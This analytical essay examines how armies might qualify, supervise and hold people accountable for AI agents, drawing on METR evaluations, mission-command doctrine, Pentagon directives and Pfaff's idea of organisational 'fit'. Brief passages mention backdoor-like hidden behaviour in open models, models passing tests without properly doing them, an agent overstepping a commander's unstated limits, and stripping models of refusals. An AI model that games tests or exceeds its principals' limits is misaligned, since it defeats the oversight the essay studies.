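Nichols's own experience of this comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has run agents in his Maryland basement to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers can hoard it. He now has dozens, running on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. He writes that he learned to give them intent by first failing at it. He reports no success rate, nobody else audits the work, and a mistake costs him only his own money. He acknowledges these limits ("I won't pretend a basement translates to a fight"), and his case depends mostly on his reasoning.

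### Competence, one task at a time

Nichols takes his qualification record from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon has grown from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours, though METR calls its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks a model can manage, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 16 hours.

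Nichols thinks commanders should set that summary figure aside and look at individual tasks. In METR's results, GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a headquarters has 30 such tasks and the model succeeds at half of the mixed ones. An officer who gave the model all 30 would get about 15 done, without knowing in advance which. With a record of the model's results on each task, the officer could give it the ten it always completes, give people the ten it never completes, and have someone check its work on the other ten. The record would not help divide the work if the model had an even chance on every task.

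Passing a hard task doesn't qualify a model for an easier one. Claude Mythos Preview passed a 30-hour task six times but failed a ten-second one twice. According to Nichols's reading of METR's raw data, it also did very well at writing software exploits that would take a well-paid expert a working day, but could not solve a cryptanalysis challenge that has defeated every model in the suite.

METR normally runs each task six times, so the two failures may have come alongside several successes that Nichols does not mention. Six runs are also too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in five would still pass all six about a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, testers would need 59 successes without a failure. Testers can run 59 copies of an agent in parallel, but nobody could put a lieutenant through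 the same exercise 59 times, so in this respect an agent is easier to qualify than a person. Reviewing the runs is slower. METR's staff check for cases in which a model passed without properly doing the task, and an evaluation of about 1,000 runs takes them at least one to two weeks.

A more serious weakness is that METR's tasks are unlike most military work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Nichols proposes that units extend existing tests or build their own. An AI intelligence agent at the captain's higher headquarters might then qualify to sort drone reports by location, but not to recognise when two reports describe the same vehicle. The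 staff would let the agent sort the reports and do the matching themselves.

The Pentagon has considered similar ideas for years. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, proposed testing such systems through a form of licensing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual on testing during development, covers "task-based certifications" and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023) recommends that the people who work with the machines also look for the machines' breaking points, by testing them repeatedly in a range of environments.

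Armies also push people until they fail, but partly for a different reason. The U.S. Army's *Understanding mission command* quotes General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted leader development to push people to failure in order to evaluate their character. A lieutenant's character will matter in the next task as well, whereas a commander who pushes an agent until it fails learns its limits on that task and perhaps little else.

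### Trust when the link is cut

Mission command requires subordinates to carry out the commander's intent when they are out of contact, and Nichols holds agents to the same standard. He therefore wants units to run models on hardware they control. An agent whose model runs in a distant data centre stops working if an enemy jams the link or bombs the building. It can also stop when a government has a dispute with a vendor, as happened with Anthropic. Nichols prefers small models with open weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) because a unit can hold, examine and retrain them. He acknowledges that the leading open models are Chinese and that a model can have hidden behaviour that survives safety training. He would use foreign models only where a unit could survive a failure.

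But a commander cannot watch an agent that is out of contact. A successful mission does not show that the agent kept within the commander's intent, because it may never have met a situation that tested it. Staff would learn more from an exercise in which they deliberately cut the link and kept recording what the agent did. Nichols would require units to preserve model versions, mission orders, the taskings that agents issue and every human intervention, which would at least let someone reconstruct what happened. In *Advance Control Directives*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people could remain responsible for a machine while out of contact by authorising its actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care.

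How much freedom an agent should have in the meantime depends partly on its commander. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. Several officers described mission command as a spectrum, in which commanders supervise a subordinate more or less closely depending on how much they trust that person's competence and understanding. This idea is useful for leading agents because it gives the captain options between approving every step and approving none. The same agent could act freely on tasks it has qualified for and need permission for the rest.

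The interviews give less reason to expect that commanders would grant that freedom. Digital links have allowed senior officers to intervene in small actions, and one officer said that mission command and micromanagement "tend to go hand-in-hand". Commanders who control people that closely will probably not give AI agents more freedom just because the agents are called subordinates.

Neads and colleagues also explain why people easily lose trust in machines. Soldiers' trust in each other includes loyalty and mutual obligation, which a machine cannot return. People therefore judge a machine on whether it is reliable, predictable and useful, and they tolerate fewer failures from it. During one British exercise, a digital command system showed some friendly units in out-of-date positions. The staff began checking every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps, whereas few commanders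 would stop using a staff officer over the same mistake.

The officers gave these interviews in 2020, mostly with robots and command software in mind. They were describing attitudes and expectations. Their account of how commanders delegate probably still applies, but their views of what machines can do are dated.

### A robot corporal

Major Andy Bell, a British logistics officer, has asked whether a machine could be the superior. His essay *Could Autonomous Systems Hold Rank?*, a 2019 competition entry published by Wavell Room, describes a fictional infantry fighting vehicle in 2050 that holds the rank of corporal. It carries eight soldiers, gives each one orders through a headset and supports their attack with its cannon. Nichols cites the essay as earlier thinking about machines and intent, but his proposal keeps people in command of agents, and he wants the Pentagon to hold off on making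 robots corporals.

Bell compares his vehicle with the nine qualities of a commander listed in British doctrine. He thinks a machine might have better understanding and judgement than people, because it could search an enormous store of past situations. Soldiers' trust is harder to earn, because a section commander is under fire with them, and Bell points out that a machine's fearlessness is very different from courage. Neads and colleagues report a similar concern among the soldiers who direct air strikes, who have consistently preferred crewed aircraft for close support, partly because an uncrewed one has no "skin in the game".

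Bell's essay assumes that a thinking machine is possible, so it is not evidence that one could lead a section. It is more useful on what rank means, noting that even mascots can hold rank and that most people with rank do staff work and command nobody. Bell thinks a sentry vehicle that fires at certain kinds of target within a set arc could already count as a private. A headquarters can therefore place an agent in its structure, making clear who tasks it and who checks its work, without giving it authority over anyone.

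### Where an agent stops resembling a soldier

Competence is only one of the seven principles of mission command that Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an American military base, lists from Army doctrine. The comparison between an AI agent and a soldier is weaker for two of the others, shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

An agent resembles a new contractor more than a lieutenant in how much understanding it shares with its commander. METR likens the work in its tests to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do with little background knowledge. A captain who tells a long-serving sergeant to keep a road open doesn't have to add that the village's only well is beside it and must not be damaged. A contractor would have to be told, and so would an agent. Soldiers also reach a common understanding through rehearsals and wargames, where the captain can see who has misunderstood. An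 agent can restate the plan fluently, but that is weak evidence of what it will do.

Initiative is useful only when it stays within the captain's intent. The lieutenant who found the crossroads under water and blocked the track did something nobody had ordered, but the captain would be pleased. INSS regards unanticipated behaviour in an autonomous system as a critical problem because it can exceed the intent. For example, an agent ordered to find enemy reinforcements might redirect the drone guarding the company's flank. That would serve the stated purpose but break a limit the captain never thought to write down. A lieutenant would probably know better. Comparing agents to subordinates therefore misleads a captain who gives an agent two sentences of intent and expects it to infer the rest.

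An agent also learns differently from a sergeant, who usually applies a correction to similar situations and keeps the skills he already had. An agent can save a note in its memory, but its model changes only when someone retrains or replaces it, and the change may affect tasks it used to do well. Nichols would therefore have a technical officer test a model again whenever the unit retrains it, whereas a soldier who takes a course does not have to requalify in everything else. A correction to a model can reach every copy, but so can a fault. Nichols compares this to a missile force, where one officer's misconduct may lead to the retesting of everyone. If one agent fails in an unexpected way, the commander should suspect all the agents that run on the same model.

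In June 2026, a national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that only a subordinate can do this, because respect requires choosing whether to keep or break a rule and a tool cannot choose. But software can depart from its instructions without choosing anything, which is a problem for his account of discipline. He also removes the refusals that vendors build into the models he uses, because they limit what his agents will do. Armies expect soldiers to refuse a plainly unlawful order, and an agent without refusals provides no such check. For military models, he proposes that engineers add training on the law of war and that service officials test the result before a unit receives it. Until those tests exist, a commander cannot count on an agent to object to an unlawful order.

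Nichols drops the comparison with subordinates when it comes to answerability and holds the human commander fully answerable for what AI agents do, though legal scholars still debate whether there is an accountability gap. He wants to prevent people from using their agents' actions as an excuse, but the word "subordinate" could work against him, since blaming a subordinate is a familiar excuse.

His main safeguard is how he would staff the first units. About six officers would each command agents for a year, each in a team of ten people. The other nine would be a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer to set boundaries before each mission and five non-commissioned officers to turn intent into standards. Agents would do everything else. Each unit would count its agents, the missions they had qualified for, and the further agents and taskings that no human had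 written.

Ten people could not read everything that dozens of agents produce, so the commander would have to answer for decisions that nobody in the unit had seen. Commanders already answer for decisions they did not see their lieutenants make, but lieutenants have a reason to be cautious because they know they will have to explain themselves afterwards. An agent has no such reason, so a commander should give it less freedom than a lieutenant with the same test results.

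## The view that AI is equipment and judgement stays with the leader

Other officers also start from the fact that an AI agent cannot be held accountable for what it does, but they conclude that it is equipment, not a subordinate. They think a leader should master it much as an infantry officer masters a mortar, by learning what it does, where it fails and when not to use it.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, made a version of this case at a conference in Florida in May 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), he said that machines "can't be held accountable" and called for a "reality check", since very few systems at the front, if any, were running true AI. He compared AI with earlier weapons going back to the sling. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports his point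 that whoever threw the first stone had to be confident of where it would land. A commander who uses AI needs the same confidence that force will stay within the law of armed conflict.

Bradley supports developing the technology. In Senate testimony a month earlier, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *SOF at the Edge* (2026), he called sustained research spending critical in areas such as AI and autonomous systems. Treating AI as equipment also leaves open how much of it to use. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* contrasts Bradley's caution with the position of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants the Pentagon to be free to use AI in any lawful military application.

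The sling comparison covers only part of what AI does. A slinger picks the target and the stone only has to reach it, whereas the captain's flagging software influences which vehicle gets picked. White and Schogol mention a Los Angeles Times report about Israeli targeting systems that tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon. He had once fought for Hezbollah and now had an administrative role rebuilding a village. Human operators oversaw the drone strike that killed him. Software can help locate such a man, but whether he is a lawful target depends on what his present role involves. On the equipment view, a person must make that judgement and have enough information to do so.

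People get such judgements wrong too. Ramos (2026) still argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which opens with a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. The equipment view depends on someone being responsible for the mistakes, whether or not people make fewer of them than machines.

### Who owns an error

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, told Axios in 2026 that the person who chooses to use a system is responsible for its errors. Under this rule, an investigator always has someone to question. A captain who knows he may be asked why he fired has a reason to look at the video first. Deleting a faulty program punishes nobody and has no deterrent effect on other programs.

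The Pentagon already applies a similar rule to software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and they must treat it as unverified until they have reviewed it. A person has to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. Teams also keep a record of which models and versions they used. Reviewing AI output before using it is easier for programmers than for a captain, because programmers can usually hold code back until someone has read it.

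A legal argument also supports the rule. International criminal law can hold commanders liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. That doctrine fits machines badly, because a machine cannot commit a crime. If the machine is equipment, the strike is the commander's own act, and the commander had a duty to take precautions before ordering it. Calling the machine a subordinate suggests a second wrongdoer where the law recognises only one. Nichols also holds the commander answerable, so the two views differ more over how to supervise the machine than over blame.

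Martell's rule depends on the word "chooses", but a captain may have had little choice about using the software. The Army bought it, the division switched it on, and a colonel may have ordered every company to use it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that critics often blame decision-support systems for what is more accurately human error. They make an exception where written procedures instruct operators to follow the software's recommendations without thinking critically. In that case it makes more sense to question whoever wrote the procedure. The rule is fairest to a captain who had the authority to refuse the software and knew enough about its faults to have a reason to do so.

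Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could have foreseen the error. A commander may still have to explain it, pay for the damage and change the unit's practice, but a court might find no crime because nobody intended the harm or was reckless about it. The equipment view therefore only partly closes what legal scholars call a responsibility gap.

### Attachment to machines

Soldiers sometimes treat equipment as more than a tool. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel for her doctoral research at the University of Washington, completed in 2013. They worked with remote-controlled robots that could not speak and made no decisions. Some named their robots after celebrities, wives or girlfriends, and some painted the name on the side. When a bomb destroyed a robot, they were angry at losing expensive equipment, but some also described a sense of loss. Still, they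 were clear that the robots were tools and said the risk of losing one did not affect their decision to send it.

If attachment did affect that decision, it would defeat the purpose of the machine, because a leader who hesitates to lose a robot may send a person instead. Carpenter's interviews do not show that this has happened, but they rely on self-reports from 23 people, and few soldiers would readily admit to protecting a robot. The interviews do show that people can become attached to a machine they know is a tool. AI agents converse fluently, so they probably encourage attachment more than a silent robot on tracks does.

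A soldier who attributes intentions to a machine can also misdiagnose its faults. If a four-legged robot keeps stopping at doorways and its operator decides that it "doesn't like" the dark, he may not check the camera. An agent that has put an enemy unit in the wrong place on the map may apologise and promise to be more careful. A lieutenant's apology would be some reason to expect better work, but the agent's is only more text, and the staff still have to find out what went wrong.

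It is uncertain how much of this comes from calling machines teammates. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made no significant difference to those judgements, but it did raise participants' scores for human-like trust in the technology and for its expected ease of use. The label therefore affected general attitudes more than decisions, at least among civilians who had read one short text. The bomb-disposal teams became attached to their robots without being officially encouraged to call them teammates. An army that banned the word "teammate" would probably see only a small change.

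Carli and Najjar (2021) argue in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* that trust in robots is rooted in anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in other things, and that this habit is natural to everyone. They would therefore ask how far, and for what purposes, such trust is suitable, instead of debating whether people should trust robots at all. If they are right, leaders need to learn to notice the habit in themselves and their soldiers, whatever the manual calls the machine.

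### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust an artefact, because it lacks the human characteristics that trust depends on. A sergeant who abandons his post betrays the captain, whereas a drone whose battery dies has only failed, as a torch might, and the sensible response is to test the battery. They argue that "reliance" is enough for machines, because "trust" implies expectations of loyalty that no machine can meet.

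*Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on diabetes apps, answers the objection by distinguishing trust between people from trust between people and AI. At their core, both involve reliance, adherence to ethical principles and vulnerability to risk, but adherence to ethical principles means something different in each.

Using "trust" in its ethical sense can do the most harm in a military unit. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who analysed the words people use to express trust and found four groups of meaning: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. People mostly apply performance trust to machines, but "I trust it" can mean either.

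Wood gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but takes no account of nearby civilians. An operator who has seen it hit 50 vehicles may tell the captain that he trusts it, and the captain may assume that it would hold back near a crowd. Another system might strike less reliably because its designers built in safeguards for civilians. Wood argues that no single scale of trustworthiness can rank the two. Whether a system should be trusted also depends on the mission. A unit fighting another army might want a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would have good reason to distrust.

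Trust is also hard to pass on. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), a conceptual paper, points out that two people may reach different views of the same system if one judges it from first-hand experience and the other from a certification label. A captain who tells a successor that the flagging software is "trusted" gives them very little information. It would be more useful to write down the conditions in which testers tried the software and the fact that it does not look for bystanders.

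Even so, the word "trust" is hard to do without, because "reliance" leaves out the attitude behind what people do. Bradley himself wants the commander to have "trust and confidence" that force will stay within the law. The equipment view therefore has a good case against describing a machine as a loyal or ethical teammate, but a weaker one against "trust" in Lee and See's sense, which does not require the machine to be loyal.

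### What the rules require of commanders

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the captain's company, this duty covers both the captain and the soldier who fires a robot's machine gun.

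The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgement in this sense can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not involve manual control of it. Bradley's promise that there will "always be a human in the loop" is therefore stricter than the directive.

The original 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, also defined an "unintended engagement" to include harm beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. So even a rule about equipment depends on a commander having stated an intent clearly enough for others to judge the result against it.

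The directive may soon change, if it has not already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and warned that people routinely confuse categories such as semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised systems and "agentic warfare".

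NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The passage on AI initiating actions concerns future systems, but under it a captain trained to start every action would instead watch for actions that need to be stopped.

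The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the most specific international text on training, but it is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under one provision, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The word "approve" extends this to a colonel who authorises a system but never operates it. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included a similar measure in a provisional text of May 2025, asking states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. Neither provision, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, sets a number of training hours or a test to pass, so a government could claim to comply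 after a single briefing.

### Equipment that plans and adapts

Critics of the equipment view reply that nobody can supervise an agent the way an officer supervises a rifle. A rifle does nothing between trigger pulls, but an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and its commander may learn of them only afterwards. Mastering equipment also depends on the equipment staying the same. What Young and Winstead's soldiers learned about their robots' faults was useful only until those faults changed.

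Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* develops this point. Most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data and then stop. Developers can test a static system in known scenarios and measure its weaknesses, and a commander can use the results to decide whether it is reliable enough. A system that keeps learning after deployment may drift away from the version that passed the tests. An enemy can increase that drift with camouflage, decoys and false signals, which the system then learns from.

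The article also describes two cases from Ukraine in which drones apparently acted without an operator. In June 2026, a Ukrainian developer claimed that ten drones had lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators found an AI chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator. None of the drones was learning as it flew. If the accounts are right, the last human judgement came before the link failed in the Ukrainian case, and at or before launch in the Russian one.

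The equipment view applies to weapons like these to some extent. Militaries have long used naval mines and homing missiles, which act after a person has released them, and they hold whoever laid or fired them responsible. That is reasonable as long as the person could roughly predict what the weapon would do and could choose a time and place where its likely mistakes were tolerable, but it becomes less reasonable as the weapon's behaviour gets harder to predict.

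This view also weakens when several programs work in sequence. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that American commanders distinguish between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. Suppose one agent flags a vehicle, a second assigns a drone and a third drafts the fire order. Because the captain approves the order, the software has formally only supported the decision, but it has also determined almost everything the captain sees. CSIS argues that regulation should treat such a software chain as a weapon system. A leader would then need to learn how the whole chain fails, including the parts that run at a headquarters 50 kilometres away.

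Wood proposes a position between equipment and subordinate. He suggests that people at first think of opaque and autonomous systems as working dogs, and of themselves as handlers instead of users. A dog adapts, acts on its own and sometimes surprises its handler, but the handler has to know what it can do, and the handler, not the dog, is responsible for the result. This keeps responsibility where Bradley and Martell want it without assuming that the machine is as predictable as a rifle. The comparison works less well for software that a vendor can replace overnight, since a handler's knowledge comes from long work with one animal. Wood also expects people eventually to regard these systems as collaborators, language that the equipment view rejects.

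An army that wants to keep treating AI as equipment could issue only static versions and retest each one after every update. That would work reasonably well for the captain's flagging software. It would work less well for an agent, because even an unchanged model can produce a new plan for each new situation. The commander would have to rely more on limits set beforehand, such as which tools the agent can access, which area it can act in, and which steps need a person's approval first.

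## The view that trust belongs to the whole organisation

Nichols and Bradley both concentrate on how a leader should treat a machine. A third view is that this leaves out most of what can go wrong. When a captain approves a strike on a flagged vehicle, other people have already determined most of what makes the decision sound or unsound. Engineers chose the training images, division staff set the alarm threshold, and an intelligence section estimated how many vehicles in the area were hostile. Another company may have noticed last week that the software confuses water trucks with launchers, and may or may not have reported it. The captain could trust the software as much as its test results justify and still hit a water truck because that report never arrived.

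The fullest version of this view comes from C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs a research department at the U.S. Army War College. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he argues that people, models, maps and procedures each do part of a combat unit's thinking, and that no one in the unit has all of its knowledge. In a longer monograph, *Fighting with Data* (2026), he borrows an example from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a ship's crew navigates. The sailors find their position using charts, instruments and each other's readings, and no sailor does the whole calculation. Asking only whether the navigator trusted the compass would miss most of the ways the ship could run aground.

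### Questions with and without an answer to check

Pfaff accepts reliability as the standard for software that identifies vehicles. An operator can go back to the sensor data, check whether the vehicle was a tank, and have the model retrained if it was not. He calls such questions puzzles, a term he takes from John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and computing power often help to find it. What the enemy intends and whether a plan will work are mysteries, which more data may not settle. A plan's outcome may not show whether it was well reasoned or the best one available, so a record of successful plans is weaker evidence than a record of correct labels.

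Pfaff's historical example is Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind, moved between two enemy forces and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat. His subordinate Sherman did not see the same possibilities, and neither man had an independent way to assess the campaign's chances beforehand. It succeeded, though Pfaff allows that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. If planning software produced a similar plan today, its accuracy at identifying vehicles would not help a staff decide whether the plan was brilliant or reckless.

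Pfaff therefore thinks commanders should ask whether the whole arrangement of people and machines fits its surroundings well enough for them to act on what it produces. He takes the idea of fit from biology. A mosquito has very limited cognition but senses what it needs to survive, and a predator does not have to catch everything it chases. Similarly, a headquarters needs an understanding of the battle that is good enough for this mission against this enemy, and it has to keep revising that understanding.

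### Three tests across two decisions

Pfaff divides fit into representation, inference and adaptation, and proposes 13 criteria under those headings. The example below starts from a case he describes, but its details and the whole second cycle are invented.

A division staff is planning the attack on the captain's village. Its software reports armoured vehicles in a nearby valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack.

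Representation concerns whether the system shows the situation accurately, in useful detail and with its uncertainty visible. Pfaff also includes the power that collecting data uses and the signals it gives off, which an enemy can detect. The staff discover that half of the valley was last observed eight hours ago, although the map shows it the same way as the rest. They mark that half as uncertain and send a drone.

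Inference concerns whether people and software together produce explanations that are plausible, consistent with what else they know, and useful for deciding what to do. The software suggests that the vehicles are a feint, and the staff add that they could be guarding a rocket battery. A battery would need ammunition trucks and would probably produce more radio traffic than a feint. Sensors pick up both, so the staff rate the battery as the better explanation, and the commander keeps helicopters away and orders a strike on the site. Pfaff calls this reasoning abduction. It leads to the best explanation available, which may still be wrong. The staff also need to ask where the numbers in a plan came from. According to Pfaff, the planning assistant Scale Donovan lacks geospatial and computational capabilities, so its figure for a column's speed would be a guess rather than a calculation.

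Adaptation concerns whether feedback changes the picture, the explanations and, if necessary, the goal. In the second cycle, the drone's video shows that the strike hit decoy transmitters and empty trucks. That alone is not much evidence against the software or the staff, since a battery was a reasonable explanation. A more worrying sign is that the software still treats radio signals as strong evidence and so keeps recommending strikes on other transmitters.

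The staff now repeat all three tests, as Pfaff recommends for every cycle. Representation has improved because the drone has updated the old half of the map. Inference has got worse because the enemy is faking the evidence the software relies on. The software has failed to adapt, so the staff adapt instead. They keep using its map, stop using its assessments of what the enemy intends, and ask whether finding the battery still matters if the company could approach the village from the other side. A single rating of their trust in the software would have hidden these differences.

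### What engineering leaves out

Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found in *Trusted Partners*, a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, that defence researchers had concentrated on building trust into the machine by making it more transparent, more robust or easier to audit, and had paid less attention to trust in human-machine teams. Konaev and colleagues call the technical work "necessary, but not sufficient", because trust also depends on people's emotions, their past experience and the organisation and culture they work in. Two battalions could receive identical software and treat it differently because one punishes officers who question a recommendation. Better models would not remove that difference, although the report predates the use of language models in headquarters.

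RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties the Army might meet in pairing soldiers with AI for particular tasks. It stresses that building a cohesive unit is already hard. In the best small units, soldiers can recognise each other in the dark by outline and gait, and the best staffs learn over time how their commander works and what he needs. RAND expects the Army to draw on civilian experience with AI but to need to adapt it substantially. A staff that has to change models mid-campaign loses some of what it has learned over time.

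Adding a machine to a team can also change how people trust each other. The U.S. Army has asked researchers what risks AI introduces into the trust between senior and subordinate commanders. A colonel whose software contradicts a captain's report has to decide which to believe, and that decision may affect how much the two trust each other later. In the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*, the researcher Schaefer-Lay explains that an established way of assessing trust is incomplete for teams larger than one person and one machine, so Schaefer-Lay's project combines several methods.

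### Whether the combination beats its parts

If the whole arrangement is what matters, people should test it as a whole. Researchers have done this many times on a small scale, mostly with civilian tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

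On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies that show such a gain.

When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, but when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

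Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that gave people a program with 73% accuracy for different tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the program, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. At classifying pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the program.

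Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the program. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that each question had two possible answers, that the person's mistakes were unrelated to the program's, and that people never changed an answer on which both agreed. Under these assumptions, people classifying birds must have chosen correctly in about 86% of their disagreements with the program to reach 90% accuracy overall. People judging hotel reviews chose correctly in about 60% of disagreements, but would have been right in nearly 70% if they had always sided with the program.

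These results create a problem for armed forces that want a person to check every target. Flagging vehicles is a decision task, and if the software becomes better at it than soldiers, having soldiers check its work may lower average accuracy. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) warns that the Pentagon might then have to choose between letting AI act without human oversight and giving up an advantage to less scrupulous enemies. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they catch rare but very harmful errors, such as a strike on a bus carrying families.

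Ryseff, an analyst at RAND, thinks it is better to build AI that is good at what people do badly. In his example, software looks for roadside bombs. Suppose there are 100 bombs and soldiers find the 70 that are easiest to see. A model that finds 60 of those 70 adds nothing to the team, while a model that finds only 20 bombs, all among the 30 that soldiers miss, raises the total to 90. An army that compared the models by themselves would buy the first because it finds more bombs. This is a good argument for Pfaff's approach, though there is little evidence that dividing work this way helps. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant.

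Most of those experiments predate the use of language models by military staffs. Accounts from such staffs resemble the result for creation tasks, but they describe experience and do not compare the staff with the AI alone. A War on the Rocks article about planning at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College reports that language models were most obviously useful for divergent thinking, when planners were still generating ideas. West Point's Modern War Institute describes a brigade whose executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to its artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them into a staff meeting. The brigade made little use of AI in developing its courses of action, which the article calls the most important finding. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also expresses doubt that language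 models are yet suitable for planning larger operations.

### Measuring fit before a battle

Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully determine fit before a plan is carried out. A staff can still measure parts of it in an exercise. Suppose trainers stage 20 unusual enemy movements and the software raises 24 flags, of which 16 are correct. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 67%, and its recall, the share of real movements it finds, is 80%. Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the two and is 0.73 here. The commander would still want to see precision and recall separately, because F1 weights them equally and a missed ambush may be much worse than a false alarm.

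Exercises also make some mysteries checkable, because the umpires know what the opposing force intends. If a staff and its software record many predictions such as "70% likely to counter-attack from the north", the staff can later check whether about 70% of them came true. Pfaff is right that one wrong prediction proves little, but a hundred predictions can show how reliable the stated probabilities are. The distinction between identifying vehicles and predicting intent is therefore less sharp than he suggests. Plans remain harder to judge, because nobody learns what would have happened under the plan the staff rejected. A real enemy may also behave quite differently from the soldiers who played it in the exercise.

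Other parts of fit depend heavily on opinion. Staff officers would score how plausible the explanations are, including their own. Pfaff also counts fit as good enough when it is better than any competitor's, so the staff would need to know how well the enemy's headquarters works.

His proposal to measure "cognitive resonance" is weaker still. This is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a system's recommendations match the commander's changing preferences and expectations. Software could score well by repeating what the commander already believes, while Sherman would presumably have given Grant's plan a low score. Pfaff himself warns that judging AI by how well it agrees with experience can reinforce bias.

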